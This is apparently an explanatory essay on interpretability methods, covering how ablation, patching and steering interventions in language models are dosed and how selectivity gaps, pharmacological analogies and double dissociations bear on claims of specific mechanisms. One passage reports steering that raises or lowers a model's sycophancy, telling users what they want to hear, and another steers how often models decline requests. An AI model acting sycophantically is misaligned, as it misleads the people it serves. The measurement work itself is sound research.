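# Selectivity of interventions in neural networks as evidence of mechanism

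## What makes an intervention in a neural network selective?

One of the main ways interpretability researchers study the inside of a neural network is to interfere with a part of it and see how the network's behaviour changes. An intervention is selective when it changes the behaviour under study and leaves the network's other abilities alone. Selectivity matters because an intervention could stop a behaviour for at least two reasons. The part may do a particular job that the behaviour depends on, which is the hypothesis of a specific mechanism. Or the intervention may have degraded the network as a whole, so that the behaviour failed along with much else, which is the rival hypothesis of generic disruption.

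A recent experiment on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, produced a result with this ambiguity. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave the model four words followed by the first three again, so that the correct next word was the fourth. Huang switched off the model's 144 attention heads (small units that carry information between words) one at a time and picked the five that mattered most on half of the examples. On the other half, switching off one of these five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average for randomly drawn heads was 0.029 nats.

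So the five heads matter for copying, but switching them off also worsened the model's performance on addition problems by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of five heads showed as large a difference between the two tasks often enough (p = 0.078) that Huang could not rule out generic disruption. The evidence for specificity was even weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274), although the same test was clearly positive on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* as a difference between causal relevance and causal role: an intervention can establish that a behaviour depends on a component and still fit several accounts of what the component does.

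Huang's test used one strength of intervention, complete removal. Most interventions also have weaker versions, and the target behaviour may change at a different strength from the one at which other behaviours start to break down. The gap between those two strengths is further evidence about selectivity, but a single full-strength test can't measure it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It updates these vectors layer by layer and uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given input. They change with the input, while the weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

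The residual stream is the running vector at each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no computing itself, and at any layer it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. This makes a transformer fairly convenient to intervene on, because a researcher can subtract, rescale or swap any one component's term in the sum. The effect of the change on later layers is harder to predict, because those layers are not linear.

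A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token into the stream at another. The feed-forward block consists of neurons and works on each token separately. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream.

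Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of intervention methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation, which is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using directions in the space of activations, most of them nearly at right angles to one another. A direction is a unit vector, and each activation extends some distance along it. Researchers call a direction a feature when it corresponds to something recognisable, such as happiness. They look for features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The word "component" covers heads, neurons, features and directions.

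### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For a head or a neuron, the researcher sets the output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice and has a drawback that Huang concedes: the network never met that value in training, so some of the damage may come from its strangeness. To ablate a direction, the researcher deletes only the part of the activation that lies along it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which concerns the direction that governs which language a model writes in, the formula is

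h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

where h is the residual stream, d the direction and μ an average activation. The dot product measures how far h sits from the average along d. The subtraction takes away exactly that much and leaves everything at right angles to d as it was.

A coding error can make even a simple ablation unselective. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side, then mixes them with one matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Removing one head therefore requires zeroing its slice before the mixing. Huang found a program that zeroed a slice of the same size after the mixing, where each channel can hold contributions from every head. The two versions gave almost uncorrelated estimates of head importance (a correlation of 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

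Patching replaces an activation instead of removing it. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such experiments, defines patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place during a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes.

Steering adds something to the stream. The researcher chooses a vector v and adds a multiple of it while the network runs:

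h′ = h + αv

According to Zhang and colleagues, a common way to compute v is to average the activations over prompts that bring out a behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention, and ranged from 0 to 30 in the experiments on the language direction.

An intervention can also remove part of a network gradually. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), the intervention multiplies one part of a Llama model's weights (the upper tail of their spectrum) by a factor between 1, which changes nothing, and 0, which deletes that part entirely. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 57.8% with the factor at 1, 53.9% at 0.75 and 46.8% at 0.5.

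### Dose, onset and gap

The dose is the size of an intervention, measured on a scale that allows comparison between components and between models. The coefficient α alone is not such a scale, because the same α can disturb a network with small activations much more than one with large activations.

A hypothesis about a component predicts a change in some behaviour, the target effect, and implies that other behaviours should stay as they were. A loss in any of those others is collateral damage. As the dose rises from zero, the target effect may at some point cross a threshold that the researcher has stated. The lowest dose at which this happens is the effect onset. The damage onset is the lowest dose at which collateral damage crosses its own threshold. The selectivity gap is the distance between them, as a ratio:

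selectivity gap = damage onset ÷ effect onset

Clean doses, which produce the target effect without crossing any damage threshold, exist if and only if the ratio is above 1. As steering strength increases, it eventually reaches the coherence limit, beyond which the output degenerates into repetition or nonsense.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a dose sweep for a steering direction that makes a small language model rely more on the text in its prompt. One measure of side effects is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. It was 0.019 at a dose of 10, 0.076 at 20, 0.117 at 25 and 0.303 at 40, so with a threshold of 0.1 the damage onset lies between 20 and 25. At a dose of 20, steering helped on 10.2% of inputs and hurt on none, and scores on two general tests of knowledge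 and reasoning fell by no more than noise could explain. By these criteria 20 is a clean dose, although it is close to the damage onset.

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) shows the whole sequence from effect to breakdown, using steering meant to suppress needless calls to outside tools. The obvious side effect would be that the model also fails to call a tool when it needs one. Up to a dose of 0.4, accuracy on prompts that require a tool stayed exactly at its original value of 0.808. The steering's effect exceeded that of a matched control (an arbitrary direction of the same size, applied in the same place) by a steadily growing margin up to a dose of 0.6, and at stronger doses the output degenerated.

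A researcher can locate information accurately in a network and still find no dose at which steering there is selective. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tested interventions on 3,000 records. Steering along one type of learned direction reached the target on 13.1% of them and met the standard for a clean outcome on 12.3%, so success was rare, but most successes were clean.

### The therapeutic index

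Pharmacologists use the same kind of ratio. A drug's ED50 is the dose that produces a given effect in half of the people who take it, and its TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half. The therapeutic index is TD50 divided by ED50. StatPearls' *ED50* lists warfarin, lithium and theophylline as drugs with a low index, which need close monitoring, and penicillin as a drug with a very high one. *Controlled Drug Delivery Systems* calls the range of doses that balances benefit against harm the therapeutic window. Clean doses are its counterpart in a network. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* describes a class of cancer drugs for which benefit and toxicity coincide when the index is close to or below one, and a higher dose cannot separate them.

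An index built from midpoints does not reflect the steepness of the dose-response curves, so two drugs can have the same index even if one does a good deal of harm at its working dose and the other does almost none. On the standard S-shaped curve, the effect of a dose C, as a share of its maximum, is Cⁿ / (ED50ⁿ + Cⁿ), where n sets the steepness. If toxicity follows a curve of the same shape and the TD50 is four times the ED50, an index of 4, then toxicity at the ED50 is 1 / (1 + 4ⁿ) of its maximum, which is 20% for n = 1 and 0.4% for n = 4.

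Some definitions avoid part of this problem by measuring toxicity from where it starts. In *Dose-Response Relationships*, Farinde divides the minimum toxic concentration by the median effective concentration. A criterion used by the FDA, the American drug regulator, is even closer to the selectivity gap. According to StatPearls, the FDA counts a drug's margin as narrow if the minimum toxic and minimum effective concentrations in the blood differ by less than a factor of two. However, a ratio based on onsets changes whenever someone moves a threshold. The comparison with drugs is also loose in one respect. A clinical trial has many patients, whereas an experiment on a network usually has one network and many prompts, so the average over prompts has to take the place of the median patient.

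Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, applies the pharmacological picture to single neurons. A push along the vector that a neuron adds to the stream does nothing at a low dose, can control the behaviour in a middle range, and makes the output collapse at a high dose. Coherent control exists only if the behaviour flips at a lower dose than the one that causes the collapse. Liu argues that experiments have reached contradictory verdicts because they used a fixed dose set by convention, and the same neuron can appear controllable at one dose and merely destructive at another. Liu's upper limit is the dose at which the output becomes incoherent, but a network can lose abilities well before that point. Liu's window may therefore be wider than the selectivity gap, and may exist even where every dose that flips the behaviour also damages other abilities.

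### One dose against the whole range

The following example is invented. A researcher steers a model along three directions, A, B and C, with doses on a common scale.

| Direction | Effect onset | Damage onset | Selectivity gap | At dose 6 | At dose 7.5 | At dose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 4 | effect only | effect only | effect and damage |
| B | 7 | 8 | 1.14 | neither | effect only | effect and damage |
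| C | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | damage only | damage only | effect and damage |

At dose 10, all three directions change the target behaviour and harm something else, so a researcher who tests only there has no grounds for telling them apart. A changes the target behaviour over a fourfold range of doses before it harms anything else. C starts to harm other behaviour at 5 and changes the target behaviour only at 9, when the network is already malfunctioning, which is roughly what one would expect of generic disruption. Explaining why a gap like A's should count in favour of a specific mechanism takes a longer argument. A test at 7.5 would also mislead, because A and B both appear selective there.

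Published selectivity scores can describe an intervention at only one dose. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) zeroes attention heads in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A head's selectivity is the damage to the target family of tasks minus the largest damage to any other family. For clock-time arithmetic in the model Qwen, removing a set of five heads damaged the target by 1.875 nats and the worst-hit control by 0.486, a difference of 1.389. Quirke found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task family. In two more combinations, the set damaged the target but had broader side effects, and the remaining three failed the criterion.

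Subtracting the largest control damage is strict but sensible, since an average over many controls can hide one serious loss. But the score compares the sizes of the effects at a single dose, so it doesn't show which effect appears first as the dose rises. Suppose that at dose 10 each of the three invented directions damages the target behaviour by 2 nats and the worst-hit control by 0.5. All three score 1.5. C has no clean dose, but it scores the same as A because its target effect climbs steeply once it has begun. The score can also understate selectivity. If A's collateral damage catches up with its target effect at dose 12, A scores zero there, and a researcher who tested only at 12 would dismiss it.

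Quirke's experiment used only one dose, complete removal, so its 13 clean results don't show whether partial removal would have hurt the target or the controls first. Scaling the heads' outputs down in steps would settle that with some extra runs, if the steps are fine enough. For direction B, for example, a sweep at doses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 misses the clean doses between 7 and 8, because there is neither effect nor damage at 6 and both at 8.

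## Why would a gap between effect and damage point to a specific mechanism?

A wide selectivity gap is evidence for a specific mechanism only if generic disruption would rarely produce such a gap. Suppose a researcher steers a model along a direction thought to serve arithmetic, and also tests nine control behaviours, such as grammar, translation and factual recall. Arithmetic starts to fail at a dose of 2, and none of the controls suffers until a dose of 8, a fourfold gap.

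### What each hypothesis predicts

If the network uses the direction for arithmetic, pushing on it directly introduces errors into that computation. Grammar is disrupted only indirectly, for instance because later layers receive an input unlike anything in training, and this usually takes a stronger push. So the effect onset should probably come before the damage onset. It may not if the direction also serves other behaviours, or if another component compensates and delays the effect.

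If the push is generically disruptive, it degrades everything the network does, including arithmetic and the nine control behaviours. If all ten are equally robust, arithmetic fails first about one time in ten, and it leads by a factor of four even less often. With one control instead of nine, arithmetic would fail first half the time, so this result would be much weaker evidence of a specific mechanism.

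Now put numbers on this, again invented. Before the experiment, the researcher thinks the odds of a specific mechanism are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A fourfold gap has probability 0.6 under a specific mechanism and 0.1 under generic disruption. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr(gap | specific mechanism) ÷ Pr(gap | generic disruption) = 1/4 × 0.6/0.1 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60%. This result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so values of 0.06 and 0.01 would also give 60%. If a specific mechanism and generic disruption both made a gap certain, the gap would not be evidence for either. A missing gap is also evidence here, because it has a probability of 0.4 under a specific mechanism and 0.9 under generic disruption. It would lower the researcher's estimate from 20% to 10%.

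The calculation assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true, which leaves out mixed cases. It also depends heavily on the 0.1, which was small because we assumed ten equally robust behaviours. A researcher can estimate that number by trying many arbitrary interventions of the same size and counting how often such a gap appears.

### Fragile behaviours fail first

Some behaviours are easier to disrupt than others. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who walks normally but has trouble running. Running demands more of the knee, so the injury doesn't show that the knee is only for running. Similarly, a model may need to get every step right to multiply two long numbers, while it can still write grammatically with a good deal of noise. Almost any damage would then impair its arithmetic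 before its grammar.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, shows how such an order arises in small networks. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on regular items, which follow a common rule, and irregular items, which do not. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs, and Bullinaria counted its output as correct if the sum had the correct sign and was more than 2.2 away from zero. Training pushes regular items further past this threshold than equally frequent irregular ones, because what the network learns from one regular item also helps with the others. Damage moves the sums back towards zero, so the items nearest the threshold fail first. Bullinaria found this order when he removed connections, removed hidden units or shrank all the weights. Adding random noise to the weights shifted the sums in random directions instead of shrinking them, but the irregular items still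 tended to fail first.

Uniform damage can produce a wide gap. Suppose the sum behind a correct arithmetic answer is 2.75, the sum behind a correct piece of grammar is 11, and the threshold for both is 2.2. If damage shrinks both sums by the same percentage, arithmetic falls below the threshold after a loss of 20% and grammar after a loss of 80%. This fourfold gap appears even though no part of the network is specific to arithmetic.

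A researcher who takes this possibility seriously might raise the probability of the gap under generic disruption from 0.1 to 0.4. The posterior odds are then 1/4 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.375, so the experiment raises the probability of a specific mechanism only from 20% to about 27%. A wider gap wouldn't necessarily be stronger evidence, because generic disruption could also produce one if the behaviour were closer to its threshold and failed earlier.

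### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they study brain damage. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, which may mean only that one task is harder. So they look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, which completes a double dissociation. Bullinaria cites a classic pair from research on reading. Patient KT could read all regular words and all invented words, but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. If one kind of word were just more vulnerable to damage, that could explain one patient's pattern but not both.

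The equivalent in a network would be two attention heads, P and Q, where ablating P impairs arithmetic but spares grammar, and ablating Q impairs grammar but spares arithmetic. Fragility is a property of the behaviour, so the more fragile behaviour should be impaired more whichever head is ablated. If arithmetic is more fragile, the result for P is unsurprising, but the result for Q is very surprising.

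Suppose, continuing with invented numbers, that the researcher arrived at 0.4 by giving arithmetic an even chance of being fragile and putting the probability of the gap under generic disruption at 0.7 if arithmetic is fragile and 0.1 if it isn't. Suppose also that Q's result is nine times as probable if arithmetic is not fragile as if it is. Q's result then lowers the chance that arithmetic is fragile from 50% to 10%, which lowers the 0.4 to 0.16 and raises the probability that P is specific from 27% to 48%. Even if Q's result ruled out fragility altogether, the estimate would only return to 60%. In this calculation, the double dissociation removes one objection to the evidence about P but leaves any others in place.

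Two patients can show opposite patterns of impairment when they have lost different amounts of the same resource, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. If arithmetic and grammar depend on that resource in different ways, mild damage may impair arithmetic more and severe damage may impair grammar more. The mildly damaged patient would still do better on both tasks, so a stricter test requires each patient to outperform the other on one of them. For the two heads, this means that ablating P must hurt arithmetic more than ablating Q does, and the reverse must hold for grammar.

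### Plaut's network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a network that had no separate part for either ability. The network mapped a written word to its meaning and then to its pronunciation. According to Bullinaria, it had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, and it learned 40 words. Groups of ten hidden units linked these layers. Another ten units, called "clean-up" units, were attached to the meaning units and helped the network settle on the exact meaning of a word. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones.

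When Plaut removed connections between the letters and the hidden units, the network mainly had trouble reading abstract words, and when he removed connections to the clean-up units, it mainly had trouble with concrete words. Real patients show both patterns. CAV could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Yet the network used the same units for both kinds of word. Plaut concluded that the specialisation behind a double dissociation need not correspond in any transparent way to the network's structure. He also found that individual lesions of equal size varied in their effects, which made him wary of drawing conclusions from single patients. Malharin and colleagues describe his results as showing that random damage in either place could produce either deficit.

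Malharin and colleagues then tried a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed 10% to 80% of the connections in steps of 10%. Removing connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every severity some copies showed the reverse, so damage at a single site produced both halves of a double dissociation. Removing connections among the meaning units nearly always hurt concrete words more. These are weak dissociations, though, because Malharin and colleagues counted a copy as showing one whenever its error was larger for one kind of word, even if it had got worse at both.

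*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) explains apparent double dissociations in another single-mechanism network as the tails of a bell curve. If the effects of lesions vary by chance, some lesions will impair one task much more than the other, and some will do the reverse. A researcher who picks out these extremes will have a double dissociation.

### How far Plaut's result weakens the inference

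Chance variation is a smaller problem for network researchers than for neuropsychologists, who cannot repeat a stroke and tend to hear about the most striking patients. A network researcher can damage the same place in a hundred copies and report the average, or choose components using half the examples and test them on the rest, as Huang did with GPT-2.

Network size also matters. Bullinaria reports that apparent double dissociations in small networks turned into single ones as the networks grew. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that removing it swings the result in either direction. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total they fed into, because other contributions offset them, but very few were with 100 hidden units. Plaut's hidden layers had ten units each, so their small size may explain some of the variation between his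 lesions. Current language models have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer but far fewer attention heads, so a test that ablates five heads may have the same weakness.

Averaging cannot explain away the difference between Plaut's two lesion sites, and Bullinaria argues that the difference was real. Abstract words have few features of meaning, so they made less use of the clean-up units and depended more on the direct connections. The two sites did different jobs, and the double dissociation correctly indicated this. But it would have been a mistake to call the clean-up units a module for concrete words. I would make the same mistake if I inferred an "arithmetic head" from the result for P, because the head may do something more general that arithmetic needs more than grammar does.

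Bullinaria's own counterexample is harder to answer. He trained a network on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, presenting the irregular ones about 30 times as often. With suitable amounts of damage, the network produced a double dissociation that passes the stricter test, although every part of the network helped process both kinds of item. The result required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, and between two kinds of damage (removing units and removing connections). Both kinds of damage affected mostly regular items at first and mostly irregular items later. A researcher who compared when losses began, using a low threshold for loss, would therefore find the same order for both kinds of damage and no double dissociation.

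Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation cannot be a general rule for uncovering a system's structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. He also points out that a single dissociation can be informative. For example, patients who can read real words but not invented ones challenge some network models of reading. This fits the argument from probabilities, in which a single dissociation is strong evidence whenever the rival theory makes it improbable.

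### A test on large language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for dissociations in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron they computed

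score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer responds to a small change in that neuron. A high score requires a neuron both to react to the difference between the questions and to influence the answer.

Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores on one task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated these neurons while the model worked on a different task, replacing each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the new question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains.

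| Domain | Own neurons ablated, own tasks | Own neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.46% | 0.38% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.01% | 1.91% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.14% | 4.22% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 1.99% | 3.72% |

The overall figure of 25.9% is weighted towards formal reasoning, which has the largest drop and supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the figure to about 19%, still far above the drop across domains.

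Fragility cannot explain the results for language and formal reasoning, because fragile tasks would fail first whichever neurons were removed. Formal tasks lost 32.0% when their own neurons were removed but 1.91% when another domain's were, and language tasks lost 20.4% and 0.38%. The comparison also controls for the size of the intervention, since every ablation within a model removes the same share of neurons, and the neurons from other domains also have a function.

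Fragility could explain more of the results for physical and social reasoning. Tasks in these domains lost about 4% when another domain's neurons were removed, around ten times as much as language tasks did. They may share some computation with the other domains, or they may be easier to disrupt. The models' accuracy was similar in all four domains, between 81% and 85%, but tasks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Bullinaria's network, for example, could answer two items correctly with one much closer to its threshold. Removing social neurons reduced performance on social tasks only about twice as much as removing other domains' neurons did, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.146). Removing social neurons also did not affect social tasks significantly more than other tasks (p = 0.074).

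Ablating neurons by swapping in their activations from another input may exaggerate the contrast between domains. A neuron that distinguishes singular from plural may have almost the same activation on 86 + 15 as on 86 + 16, so the swap changes almost nothing, and the arithmetic task is perturbed much less than a grammar task would be. Setting the neurons to zero avoids this problem. When Han and colleagues did so in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9% to 6.2%, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9% to 3.7%. Tasks in other domains lost 0.7% or less, so the dissociation was still present, but the effects were much smaller.

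Shared wording is another possible explanation, because tasks in one domain use similar vocabulary and templates. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many important neurons they had in common and compared the groups with the four domains. Agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by text similarity instead gave an agreement of 0.39 at best, so wording probably explains only part of the pattern.

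Han and colleagues also varied the share of neurons they ablated in Qwen2.5-32B, which gives a rough dose series. At shares of 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, accuracy within the domain fell by 15.0, 18.3, 29.0 and 43.0 points, and accuracy on other domains' tasks fell by 1.2, 2.0, 6.2 and 16.6 points. With a threshold of 15 points for both, the effect onset is at or below 0.05% and the damage onset is between 1% and 5%, so the selectivity gap is at least 20. That figure overstates the neurons' selectivity, because the most important neurons are ablated first and larger shares add less specialised ones. A loss of 15 points is also a lenient threshold for damage. With a threshold of 2 points, the damage onset falls between 0.05% and 0.1%, and the series would have to start at much smaller shares to locate the effect onset.

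## How are the dose and the intended effect measured?

Han and colleagues found a selectivity gap of 20 or more in their dose series, where they measured the dose as the share of neurons ablated and the effect as lost accuracy. Other measures could have produced a different gap for the same neurons.

### The unit of dose

A steering coefficient α is a poor measure of dose on its own, because its effect also depends on the length of the vector it multiplies and the length of the activation being steered. The same push disturbs a short activation more than a long one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that activations grow longer with depth, so the same push is relatively weaker in later layers.

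Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, deals with this in two steps. Raj first rescales the directions for seven behaviours so that all of them have the same length within a layer. This makes α comparable between behaviours but not between layers or models, so Raj also reports

relative dose = length of the added vector ÷ average length of the unsteered activations at that layer

A relative dose of 0.2 is a push one fifth as long as a typical activation.

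*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the dose relative to the length of each token's own activation, rather than an average length. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a far longer activation than the rest, so including it in an average makes the dose look smaller than it is for the other tokens.

Some researchers measure the dose in units of the steering direction's length. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads images and text, the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391 and the directions had lengths of 33 to 59, so a dose of one activation length would have been about seven times as strong as a dose of one direction length. Either unit is reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used can misjudge the dose by that factor.

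A poorly chosen unit of dose can create an apparent trend. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models from the Qwen3 family towards concepts such as Paris. Larger models seemed easier to steer at a fixed coefficient, but that coefficient amounted to 12% of the activation's length in one model and 27% in another, with no clear relation to model size. The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues corrected the unit. The unit was only part of the problem, because the trend also disappeared when they used a stricter measure of the effect or chose the layer and dose on separate concepts.

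For one direction at one layer, the choice between these units doesn't affect the selectivity gap, because dividing both onsets by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. The unit does matter when comparing the onsets of different directions or deciding how strong a matched control should be. A unit not proportional to α, such as the angle by which a push turns the activation, would also change the gap. According to *Leverage Is Not Reach*, normalisation discards the activation's length before it reaches later layers, so a push affects them only through this angle. If the push is at right angles to the activation, relative doses of 0.5 and 2 turn it by 27 and 63 degrees, so a fourfold gap in dose is only a 2.4-fold gap in angle.

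### Graded ablation

An ablation also has a dose. A researcher can remove a fraction λ of what lies along a direction:

h′ = h − λ((h − μ) · d) d

To vary the dose for a head, the researcher multiplies its output by 1 − λ. Setting λ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 gives the full ablation described earlier. The experiment on the upper tail of Llama's weights used a similar graded removal, and the second quarter of the removal reduced accuracy by nearly twice as much as the first.

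A full ablation is one point on such a curve, and the researcher does not choose its size. It moves the activation along d to the average, so the dose is the activation's distance from that average, which varies with the input. Suppose arithmetic prompts sit 30 units from the average and grammar prompts sit 2 units from it. Arithmetic then gets fifteen times the dose that grammar does, and grammar may survive only because the ablation barely changed its activations. Reporting the size of the change for each task, relative to the length of the activation, would reveal this. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) recommends a related precaution for steering, printing how often the intervention changed anything beside every effect. Otherwise readers may take an intervention that did nothing as evidence that the component doesn't matter.

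Researchers can also measure the dose of an ablation by the number of heads they remove. This is convenient, but heads differ greatly in their effects. In Huang's GPT-2 experiment, one of the top five heads had about fourteen times the effect of a random head. The dose-response curve therefore depends on the order in which heads are removed. It also depends on backup heads, because removing one of two heads that do the same job may have no effect, although removing both has a large effect.

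### Sign, spacing and onset

Researchers can add a steering vector or subtract it. If the network uses the vector's direction for the target behaviour, switching from one to the other should normally reverse the effect, whereas general damage increases either way. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived in a simplified model that the error in predicting ordinary text rises on both sides of zero, at first with the square of the dose. They found the same U-shape in real language models. At very large doses the error levels off, because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

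Raj's results include one behaviour that steering moved in both directions and one that it moved only upward. A judge model scored free-form answers from 0 to 4. The score for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. The score for hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, which looks more like disruption than control. Even for sycophancy, negative steering moved the score about twice as far as positive steering, so the onset needs a separate estimate for each sign.

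Since the gap is a ratio, it is usually best to space doses by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Raj used equal steps of 0.5 up to a coefficient of 2, so the lowest two nonzero doses differ by a factor of two and the highest two by only a third. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on any of three benchmarks, the procedure chose a dose of zero in 32 of 56 cases. Some of these may have had a clean dose between 0 and 0.5, a range Raj did not test.

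The simplest estimate of an onset is the lowest tested dose that crosses the threshold. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used this estimate for features from sparse autoencoders. Their threshold was a rise of 10 percentage points in how often the model declined a request, and their coefficients included 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. In one layer of the smaller of two Gemma models, 87 of 100 features had an onset of 2, 3 or 5. When the recorded onset is 5, the true onset is above 3 and at most 5. If damage first appeared at 10, the recorded gap would be a factor of 2, but the true gap could be between 1 and 3.3.

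In a deep layer of the larger Gemma model, 46 of 100 features had not crossed the threshold at a coefficient of 20, so Khan and colleagues could conclude only that these features' onsets were above 20. The mean onset of 4.83 for that layer covers only the other 54 features, so it makes the layer look easier to steer than it is.

Noise tends to make the recorded onset too low, because each additional dose tested is another chance to cross the threshold by luck. The threshold used by Khan and colleagues leaves some room for this, because rewording the prompts in pilot runs moved the rate by only 3 or 4 points. Another safeguard is to require the next dose to cross the threshold too.

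### Potency and efficacy

A curve fitted to all the doses uses the data better than a search for the first crossing. The usual choice is the four-parameter logistic curve, which adds a starting level and a final level to the S-shaped curve for drugs:

R(D) = b + (t − b) · Dⁿ / (mⁿ + Dⁿ)

R(D) is the response at dose D, b is the response without any intervention, and t is the level the response approaches at high doses. The midpoint m is the dose at which the response is halfway between b and t, like a drug's ED50, and n sets the steepness of the curve.

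Potency describes where the curve lies on the dose axis, and a lower midpoint means a more potent intervention. Efficacy is how far the response can move, measured as the distance between b and t. An intervention can be very potent but not very effective if a tiny dose produces its full effect and that effect is small.

The effect onset depends on both. If the threshold corresponds to a share q of the full effect, the fitted curve crosses it at

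onset = m · (q / (1 − q))^(1/n)

Suppose a behaviour appears in 10% of outputs without steering, the threshold is 30%, m is 4 and n is 2. If steering can raise the behaviour to 90%, the onset is 2.3. If steering can raise it only to 50%, the onset is 4, although the potency is the same. A direction that never gets the behaviour above 25% has no onset.

A logistic curve either only rises or only falls, but real responses sometimes reverse direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicted that the frequency of the target concept would follow an S-shaped curve as the dose increased. They mostly found this, but in some cases punctuation displaced the relevant words at certain doses. Wu and colleagues saw the effect rise and then decline as stronger steering degraded the output. Fitting a logistic curve to data that include such a decline can give a meaningless midpoint.

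### Why one dose cannot separate them

Researchers usually choose a steering dose in ordinary chat and may then use it in an agent, where the model works through a task over several turns and can call tools. The gain ratio, which is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same dose, is one way to describe how well the steering carries over. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, tested whether this ratio can distinguish a change in potency from a change in efficacy.

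Pinto steered six models to decline requests either more or less often, which gave eight combinations of model and direction, with about 200 prompts for each. Every sweep used at least five doses over at least a fourfold range and had to include the midpoint. As a check, Pinto also ran at least five random directions of the same length at every dose, but did not subtract their effects from the fitted curves. A combination stayed in the main analysis only if both midpoints lay below the dose at which the steering direction no longer separated chat from agent better than random directions did. Two of the eight failed this test.

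| Model | Model declines | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | more often | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | less often | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | less often | 17.0 | 6.19 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | more often | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | more often | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
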